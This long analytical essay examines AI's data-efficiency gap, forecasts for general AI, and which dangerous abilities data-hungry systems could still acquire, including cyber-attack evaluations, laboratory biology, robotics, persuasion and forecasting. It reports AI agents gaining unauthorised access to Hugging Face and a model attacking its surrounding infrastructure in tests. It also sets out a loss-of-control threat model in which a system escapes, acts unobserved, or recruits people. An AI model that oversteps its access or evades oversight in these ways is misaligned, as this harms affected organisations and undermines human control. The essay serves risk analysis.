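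Training is harder to do on one card. A good gaming card can do roughly 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so it would take 95 years to perform the commenter's lifetime total. To finish in one year, the new method would have to learn with about a hundredth as many calculations. Byrnes thinks training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022.

But his broader worry would still apply if the project took a hundred cards. A small company could afford that many, and they could do the commenter's total computation in about a year. Governments that try to control AI by watching the largest data centres could miss such a project.

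### Known parts and more computing power

In the 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Samuel Knoche argues that no major ingredient is missing. In his view, most of the apparent gap exists because the comparisons are unfair, the networks are much smaller than a brain, and developers have had little reason to use less data. He thinks developers can close most of the rest with methods that already exist in some form, including world models, replay, synthetic data and continual learning. The remaining work is mostly to combine these methods and make them work outside games and other narrow settings.

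Nearly all of them save data by using more compute. Knoche therefore also rejects Byrnes's claim that a gaming card would be enough, and thinks training a general AI would take at least a thousand times as much computing power as the best gaming card provides. He infers that governments can still control training by limiting compute. This only follows if the true figure is well above his minimum, because a cluster of a thousand gaming cards would be tiny compared with today's largest data centres.

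The evidence for Knoche's main claim is incomplete. Known methods have cut the text needed for pretraining about tenfold in small experiments, and nobody has combined all the parts on his list in one general system. He gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is a useful prediction because it can be tested. He also accepts that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a world model that helps with new tasks. He and Sutskever may therefore disagree mostly about how big the missing ideas are.

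### What separates the positions

| Pair | What they disagree about | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and Sutskever | Whether AGI needs several separate breakthroughs | One method that improves planning, reliability and data efficiency together |
| Bouchard and Byrnes | Whether the brain's method is simple enough to find within a few decades | A theory of the cortex that works as a practical learning program |
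| Bouchard and Knoche | Whether known methods are enough once combined | A combined system that learns many new jobs from human amounts of data |
| Sutskever and Byrnes | How much compute the new method would need | Better measurements of how much calculation a neuron does |
| Sutskever and Knoche | Whether people use an undiscovered principle of learning | Whether world models and lasting memory make language models generalise as people do |
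| Byrnes and Knoche | Whether one method could save both data and compute on a huge scale | A small system that learns general skills cheaply from scratch |

Sutskever is in the fourth row because he accepts that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make human-like learning harder to reproduce. LeCun's view of what language models lack is closest to Bouchard's, but like Sutskever, he expects a particular line of research to supply it.

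An exact measurement of the data gap would not resolve any of these six disagreements, because none of them is about how many words a child hears.

### Could AI find the missing part itself?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves whether that can work for a later essay. He complains that people either dismiss the idea that AI could speed up its own development or assume that doing so will produce a godlike system.

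Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a more detailed forecast. The forecast starts when a company could make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Since people and AI are good at different things, together they might then make perhaps ten times as much progress as the people alone. Forethought expects AI to be worse than people at learning from little data even then, but to compensate with speed, knowledge and the number of copies working at once.

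This weakness would matter most when AI invented something new. Today's models understand the transformer, the standard design for language models, because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. A design that AI had just invented would have only a few AI-written papers about it. A system that needs thousands of examples might understand its own discovery poorly, and would have to use compute to write a large amount of practice material about it. Forethought calls this extra compute a paradigm tax.

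Forethought expects the tax to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. For example, if three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and the tax makes each take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still comes faster than the one before. This assumes that the tax stays about the same, but it could grow if each new method were further from anything people had written about. Forethought also concedes that a shortage of compute could prevent the acceleration.

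Forethought's forecast relies on past improvements in software, which it describes as getting the same results from less compute and data. But most of the available measurements are of compute, and Forethought accepts that better data may account for much of the measured gain. A trend toward needing less compute is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers would soon find ways to train models on much less data.

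Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new method. He expects them to be useful research tools, like the software libraries researchers already use. If they did find it, he adds, his concern would change little, because the world would then face the same powerful system.

### What automated research has achieved

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that the system needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

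In the same month, Anthropic published its own measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and leading supervised work is different from deciding which problems are worth studying.

Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general success rate, and newer models have come out since, but the study suggests that programming was not the main obstacle.

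Finding a better learning method probably needs the judgement that these agents lacked. But AI is well suited to part of this search, because a program can score each attempt. In the Slowrun contest, for instance, an agent could try thousands of changes and check which one produces the model that best predicts unseen text after training on 100 million tokens. However, it might find tricks that work only at that scale. Training first on cellular automata was such a trick, and somebody had to design the larger experiment that showed this.

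### Companies looking for a better learner

Several new companies are looking for alternatives to the standard approach. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by November 2025. Sutskever told Patel that it had made "quite good progress" in the past year, but outsiders know little else about it, as *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes. LeCun's AMI raised a reported $1 billion in its first round. He says its video models can already detect physically impossible events on screen, which is a modest step towards a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen. Richard Sutton's Oak Lab and Q Labs are also looking for alternatives. Q Labs has the clearest public measurement, the roughly tenfold saving in its Slowrun contest.

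These companies have not yet shown a general system that learns as efficiently as a person. Their funding still makes a discovery more likely, particularly if the field has neglected the problem. Sutskever says there are now more companies than ideas, and LeCun says Silicon Valley is stuck on one recipe, but both run companies that depend on investors agreeing with them.

A discovery also wouldn't necessarily need a frontier company's budget. Sutskever points out that AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Larger experiments later persuaded the rest of the field to adopt the transformer. A small group could find the missing ingredient but still need a large group to turn it into general AI, unless Byrnes is right about compute.

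### How much should the gap move a forecast?

The effect depends on how likely it is that general AI needs an undiscovered ingredient, and on how soon someone might find and use it. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives general AI a 40 per cent chance by the end of 2032 if known methods are enough. The table shows how the forecast changes with both factors. It uses the 14 per cent that comes from treating every date in Sutskever's range as equally likely, and the 0.1 per cent from Bouchard's upper limit.

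| Chance that a new ingredient is necessary | Forecast with a 14% chance of having it in time | Forecast with a 0.1% chance of having it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 27% | 20% |
| 90% | 17% | 4% |

If there is an even chance that general AI doesn't need the missing ingredient, being nearly certain that nobody will find it by 2032 only halves the forecast. To get below one in a thousand, this forecaster would have to be at least 99.75 per cent sure that known methods are not enough. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. No combination of known methods has matched people across a wide range of tasks, but models have improved quickly at learning unfamiliar games, and researchers have barely tried to combine the most promising methods.

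The gap is therefore a good reason to expect general AI somewhat later than recent progress alone would suggest, but not to rule it out within ten years. It should also make forecasters less confident that they will see general AI coming. If Knoche is right, new abilities should arrive unevenly as companies add the missing parts and pay for more compute. If Byrnes is right, language models could stall for years, and a different method could then advance suddenly without warning.

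## Can systems that need vast data still become dangerous?

A trained system keeps its skills however much data it needed to learn them, and its developer can copy the system. For some kinds of harm, then, needing more data than a person may matter only during training. This is a reason to doubt the last premise of the argument that AI will not become dangerous soon, which is that a harmful system would need to learn roughly as efficiently as a person.

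### One training run, many copies

Every surgeon has to train from the beginning, however many surgeons there already are. A developer can train a network once and run as many copies as the available chips allow, so the practice behind each copy is

practice per copy = practice the system needed / number of copies

Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of practice to learn a skill and a system needs 10,000 times as much, or 10 million hours. If the developer divides that practice among a million copies of the system, each copy needs 10 hours, a hundredth of what the person needed. With 10,000 copies, each would need 1,000 hours, the same as the person.

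In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who learns as inefficiently as a deep learning system and has to read all the public code on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, because they could work on only one project at a time afterwards.

Running the copies also takes hardware, but far less than training does. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, an analysis from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips and need only a few dozen to run one instance. Its simple model of what an AI company can produce is

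output is proportional to I × T^c

where I is the compute spent on running the model, T is the compute spent on training it, and c is about 1, though very uncertain. If c is exactly 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples the output, because there are twice as many copies and each does twice as much with the same compute. The relation can hold only over a limited range. Capacity is also growing quickly, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

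Someone who wants to do harm may not have to pay for any of the training. Developers train models to write and check software for paying customers, and a criminal who gets access to one pays only to run it.

### When the argument works

Sharing the cost of training helps only if the data exist or a developer can generate them. The task must also resemble the training and change no faster than the developer can retrain the system.

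In the example above, the developer could repeat the whole training run a hundred times before the practice per copy matched a person's. So when the world keeps changing, time is a bigger obstacle than cost. If collecting the data takes a year and the task changes every month, the system will always be out of date, no matter how many copies the cost is spread across.

Knoche argues that AI could automate many jobs quickly even if it stayed a hundred times less data-efficient than people indefinitely. In his view, people would keep an advantage only in work that both costs more to automate than to pay people to do and changes too fast for a model to keep up by retraining or by learning from its prompt. Patel thinks much skilled work, including software engineering, regularly involves problems very different from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers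 will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote in 2026.

AlphaZero is the classic example of a system that learned inefficiently and still became superhuman. It played 40 million practice games, according to Byrnes, which is more than 200 times the roughly 180,000 that a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years. It ended up far stronger than any human player, and its slow learning did not make it easier to beat once it was trained.

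Board games met every condition. AlphaZero generated its own data by playing, the rules determined who had won, and those rules were the same in training and in matches. Few dangerous activities meet the conditions so fully, but computer security comes closer than most.

### Why computer security suits data-hungry learners

Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, along with manuals and reports of past security flaws. A program can often check automatically whether an attempt has reached a protected part of a test network. Because the network is itself software, developers can run many copies at once for practice and reset each one after a failure, without damaging anything real.

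Models do better when they can use more compute during an attempt at a task. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the researchers multiplied the compute for an attempt by the same factor, performance rose by about the same amount, and they saw no sign of a plateau.

These advantages let developers train a skilled system even if it learns less efficiently than a person. The test results below measure skill but not learning efficiency, because developers don't publish how much security practice their models had.

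### From undefended networks to a hardened one

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. One exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks.

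AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May. It was also the first model to complete a second exercise, an attack on a simulated industrial control system. But the networks were small, and the models started with access to them. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

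OpenAI made a stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company classified it as its first model at the Critical level for cyber security. A model reaches that level in either of two ways:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help;
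- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

This was OpenAI's judgement of its own model, but outside tests also found a large improvement. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, ran the tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The success rate on easy tasks rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for Astra, and on medium tasks from 15 to 30 per cent.

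AISI also spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberate way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

| Exercise | Model | Attempts completed successfully |
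|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one cut short by a technical fault |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

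Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These are the costs of running a model that someone else has already trained.

Zero Energy was still easier than a real network of the same design. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network lacked some common protections, and it had automatic defences but no security team to respond to an attack. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

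### An opponent who adapts

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt whether a system needing vast data could defeat people trying to stop it. Developers can prepare a model for a kind of task by giving it practice, but a human opponent looks for situations it has not practised.

Opponents can undermine each condition of the shared-cost argument. There may be no record of how a particular security team behaves in a crisis. The team can deliberately make its network unlike the ones attackers are used to, and it can change its defences within hours, long before a developer could train a new model. Opposition may also be why AlphaStar's performance levelled off after it reached the top league in StarCraft II.

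Repetition also becomes less useful. Suppose each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, as it did for the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. If failures have no consequences and the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. If the defenders notice the first failure and shut the attacker out for good, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

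AlphaZero beat opponents who adapted, but those opponents could only make legal moves. An organisation under attack can disconnect its computers, call the police or go back to paper. To overcome such resistance, a system would need to keep learning from a few unrepeatable events, which is where the human advantage seems largest. Similarly, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

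Prepared skill and adaptation overlap, though. The models had to find their own way into Zero Energy, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and combine what they had learned from different systems. GPT-6 Astra also learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people, so some adaptation can happen within a single task, without retraining.

Speed can also make up for poor adaptation, because an attacker who finishes before the defenders respond doesn't have to out-think them. In November 2026, the FBI warned about criminals using ARTEX, a program that connects language models to hacking tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that its attacks are noisy enough to trigger alarms, but some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

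Defenders also benefit from shared training costs, because the same models can find flaws for a system's owner to repair. OpenAI planned to give defenders access to Astra's advanced security abilities, starting with a small group of testers. How much this helps depends on whether organisations make the repairs in time. The NCSC now advises them to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

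None of this fully answers the sceptic's objection. The Zero Energy models faced no human defenders, and the ARTEX cases don't show a model repeatedly beating a well-prepared team that was watching for it. But a model could cause many kinds of harm without repeatedly beating such a team.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

AI can cause harm in several ways that require different abilities. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to do harm. In an accident, a system does harm that nobody intended. Loss of control means a system keeps acting against people's wishes and they can't stop or correct it.

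The sceptic's reply is weakest against misuse. A criminal can choose the target, notice when circumstances change and decide what to try next, while the model supplies trained skill. The criminal can learn from a few examples even if the model can't. The criminal also doesn't need to beat the best defences, because a model that fails against a bank may succeed against a small supplier.

AI systems are already dangerous with fairly ordinary skills. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness and had no abilities that ordinary attackers lack, but their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. In one set of cases, attackers took personal information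 on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

In late November, an attack disrupted the online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack AI-enabled, citing the speed and nature of the activity (LBC, *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*). This case is weaker evidence than the FBI's because the government has not said which tools the attackers used, and the investigation was ongoing.

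Copying trained models makes misuse harder to prevent. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly relied on cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, rather than the most advanced American ones. AISI found that the best openly available models had narrowed their gap with the frontier in cyber security, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025. Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous skill, the developer can't withdraw it, and people can use it without needing the data that went into its training.

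A system can also cause accidents without defeating anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Poor adaptation can make accidents more likely, since a system may misunderstand an unfamiliar situation and still act on that misunderstanding with great skill. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a million copies may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a million people who learned the job separately would make different mistakes.

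A more skilled model won't necessarily cause more accidents. OpenAI tested whether models given a very hard task would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. The company designed this test after a known failure, so the results are weaker evidence about kinds of accident nobody has thought of.

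The sceptic's reply is most persuasive for loss of control. A system that escaped would have to keep running while people searched for it, changed their defences and cut off its computing power. It would probably also need abilities such as persuading people or operating machinery, for which training data may be scarcer. Knoche adds that a trained model might run on a single gaming card but probably couldn't improve itself much there, because further learning takes far more compute. A commenter on his essay expects language models without a learning breakthrough to become "a hobbled kind of AGI" that doesn't quickly lead to superintelligence.

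A system's need for vast data gives people more time to respond, but it doesn't guarantee that they will win. The system could avoid open conflict by acting where nobody was watching, or people might depend on it so much that they hesitated to switch it off. If it could also speed up AI research, it might help to reduce its own need for data.

A fairer test of the reply would put models against skilled human defenders on networks that neither side had seen. The defenders could change the network during the attack, and a model they caught would get no second attempt. AISI said in April that it would build exercises with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If models kept winning under those conditions, we could take much less reassurance about loss of control from their inefficient learning. If they solved networks like Zero Energy but regularly lost to human teams, the sceptic's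 distinction between prepared skill and adaptation would be much better supported.

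## Which dangerous abilities offer little data to learn from?

Computer security suits a learner that needs a lot of data, because code is plentiful and a program can often check each attempt. Many other abilities that could do harm, such as laboratory biology, physical work, persuasion, strategy and running a secret project for years, seem to offer much less practice. Models have already become skilled at some of these despite the apparent shortage.

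### Four kinds of shortage

An ability is hard for such a learner when it has one or more of these features:

- few recorded examples exist, so pretraining gives the learner little to build on;
- feedback is slow or costly, so the learner can't make many attempts;
- no simulator is faithful enough, so practice has to happen in the real world;
- opponents adapt, so methods that worked in earlier examples may stop working.

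Slow feedback matters because of simple arithmetic:

time needed = (attempts needed / attempts made at once) × time per attempt

Suppose a system needs 10,000 attempts. If each takes a minute in software and the developer runs 1,000 at once, the practice takes ten minutes. If each takes two weeks of physical work and the developer can run only 100 at once, the practice takes nearly four years.

| Ability | Recorded examples | Feedback | Simulator | Opponents who adapt |
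|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology | Many papers, fewer records of hands-on work | Often days or weeks | Poor for hands-on work | Not in the laboratory itself |
| Robotics | Little robot data, much more video of people | Quick, but mistakes can break things | Good for walking, weaker for handling objects | Usually none |
| Persuasion | Plenty of argument in text, few private conversations | Minutes for an opinion, months for lasting change | Unproven | Rivals, and listeners who resist |
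| Political and military strategy | Few comparable crises | Months or years | Games leave out too much | Always |
| Long secret projects | Few, since successful ones may never come to light | Years | None | Investigators |

The table can be misleading because a model may learn most of an ability from data about something else. Only testing models' abilities can show whether a shortage of directly relevant data matters.

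### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with hands-on work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. About half could use the internet and the best models of the time, without safety filters, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

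The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimate that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The work was harder for both groups than experts and skilled forecasters had expected. They had predicted that 27 per cent would finish with models and 12 per cent without.

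The trial measured how much a model's advice helps a person, not how well an AI system could learn the work itself. Still, it suggests that the missing data may include hand movements that are hard to describe in words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show these movements.

Developers have since made stronger claims about newer models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The warning is compatible with Hong's result, because a well-resourced group may already have the practical skill that beginners lack. But the warning is a developer's judgement of its own model, and a trial of mid-2025 models can't confirm or refute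 it.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

Developers of language models could start with the text of the web, but robotics has no comparable stock of data, as Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* points out. One common way to create such data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the movements and camera images. The largest open dataset of robot demonstrations contains only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

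Companies have gathered much more by recording people. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a model pretrained on more than half a million hours of activity that people recorded with wearable devices. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 80,000 hours, so this dataset is about six times as long. By that crude count, the gap between the model's data and a person's experience is far smaller than in language, yet the teenager can do a much wider range of manual tasks.

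Robots now do well at some repeated tasks. Generalist says its GEN-1 model succeeded 99 per cent of the time at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, after about an hour of robot data for each task. The company acknowledges that it could not reach this rate on every task it tried.

Unfamiliar surroundings are harder for robots. In Figure's own trials, humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered, completing 56 per cent of attempts, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. Evaluators made 5,699 comparisons without knowing which system they were watching, and no system completed open-ended tasks reliably. The researchers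 also trained robot models on 100 demonstrations per task. No model completed any of the five tasks tested on a humanoid robot, and the models' average progress ranged from 13 to 23 per cent.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives the example of a person learning to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot within hours. If people can do useful work through a robot's arms and cameras, its body can't be the main obstacle for those tasks, though the operator brings a lifetime of experience handling objects.

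Reliability is also a problem. The most impressive humanoid robot demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes at most, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). Doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

### Persuading strangers

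AI has out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations, although persuasion might also seem short of data, since people rarely record private conversations and note whose mind changed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in nearly 19,000 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In one experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a person or an AI system. Elite debaters, who chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

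In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters spend eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by one point, which could be due to chance. People may learn from little data, but that did not help these debaters much.

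AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. When the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. But even at that speed, general models following a prompt matched these elite debaters.

These results cover a narrow kind of persuasion. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, the participants were strangers who had volunteered for a study, and nobody argued the other side. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human effect was no longer detectable. Keeping someone's trust for years, or beating a rival who can reply, could depend on experience that is harder to get from text.

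### Forecasting events that happen only once

A strategist has to judge events that have never happened in quite the same form. Forecasting tournaments test part of this skill by scoring the probabilities entrants gave for events such as elections and new laws once the outcomes are known. Metaculus (2026), which runs such tournaments, reported in February 2026 that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

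On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI was about level with the best human forecasters on a different set of questions.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) cautions that tournament wins are more like "exhibition results" than strict contests between people and machines. The caution deserves some weight because the author works with a company that makes an AI forecaster. He thinks models still have worse judgement than people but make up for it by doing in half an hour research that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

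A unique event can still resemble many others. No election exactly repeats an earlier one, but a model's training data describes thousands of them, so the model can start from how such elections usually turn out. There was therefore more data for learning to judge single events than there appeared to be.

Choosing a strategy also requires conditional forecasts, such as how a rival would respond if a government imposed sanctions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, in a test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article thought AI was still worse than the best people at conditional questions. Feedback on these forecasts is scarcer because nobody finds out what a policy would have done if no government adopted it. A forecasting tournament also has no opponent who changes plans after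 learning the forecast.

### Ways round the shortage

Transfer from related data has worked most widely. AI forecasters are usually general models with extra software to guide their research, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains. In robotics, Figure's success rate in unfamiliar homes was only 9 per cent without pretraining on its recordings of people. Generalist's earlier model averaged 64 per cent on the three tasks above with pretraining and 19 per cent without it. GEN-1's further rise to 99 per cent also involved other changes, including reinforcement learning.

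Transfer can even work for tasks with no direct examples. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a robot folded laundry although the company had no laundry-folding data for that robot. Nguyen and colleagues found that general AI models not built for robots rivalled specialised robot models.

More related data may bring slower gains, however. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found that robots' success rates rose with the logarithm of the hours of first-person video, from 100 to 50,000 hours, so each tenfold increase in video added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, add that differences between human and robot hands and viewpoints limit how much transfers. They are developing a robot to collect data in another way, so they have an interest in stressing this limit.

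Simulation has worked for walking, where a virtual robot can fall thousands of times without damage. It has been less successful for handling objects, because small errors in simulated friction or contact can ruin a grip. Forecasting companies use a different kind of simulation, in which they give a system only information from before a past event, ask for a forecast, then change its instructions and try again. This avoids months of waiting, but it works properly only if the model did not learn the outcome during training. It also can't show how an opponent would have responded to a different move.

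Developers can also pool experience from many copies of a system, as they do with fleets of self-driving cars. Robotics has barely reached this stage. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that gathering this experience is a chicken-and-egg problem, because robots must be somewhat useful before customers will give them work to learn from.

Pooling increases the number of attempts made at once, but it can't make a two-year project finish sooner. Pooling also makes secrecy harder. If each of 100 independent copies had a 1 per cent chance of exposing a plot, the chance that at least one did would be about 63 per cent.

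Finally, developers can pay people to produce the missing data. Figure's *Introducing Index* says its app for recording everyday activities had more than 44,000 contributors a week and was receiving 30 minutes of video every second. If that rate continued, the app would collect 43,200 hours a day and match Generalist's half a million hours in under two weeks. Paying people works for skills they will demonstrate openly, such as folding towels or preparing accounts, but few would record themselves running a criminal conspiracy.

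People can also supply an ability that a machine lacks. The company 1X plans to let owners of its home robot book a remote human supervisor for difficult chores. Similarly, a person who misuses AI can do the physical work that the AI cannot. But in Hong's trial, advice from mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers.

### Which shortages still hold AI back?

Brief persuasion in text and ordinary forecasting had more data to learn from than it seemed, because general models could draw on a great deal of related writing. The models' speed also made up for other weaknesses. A list of abilities that AI lacks can soon be out of date. A year before Telling the Future, its author had written that language models could not compete with the best forecasters on social and political questions.

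Slow learning still seems to hold AI back most clearly in reliable physical work in unfamiliar places. Better hardware would help too, but when a person can operate a robot well and a model can't, the model mainly lacks skill. Training on recordings of people is narrowing this gap. The evidence about laboratory biology is weaker, because the trial was small, used older models and tested lab work done by people rather than machines.

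In strategy, AI is already good at predicting many events but less good at judging what a particular action would cause. Carrying out long secret projects has all four features, so it should be the hardest of these abilities to learn, though none of the tests described here lasted long enough to measure that. These projects also include many ordinary tasks that models have practiced plenty, such as writing messages and code. But models lack experience of staying undetected for months while other people investigate.

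A system doesn't need every ability itself if it can get help. One that was good at persuasion could try to recruit people for physical work, so the clumsiness of robots would be less of a safeguard. But each recruit could refuse, make mistakes or tell the police, so relying on them would make a long project harder to keep secret.
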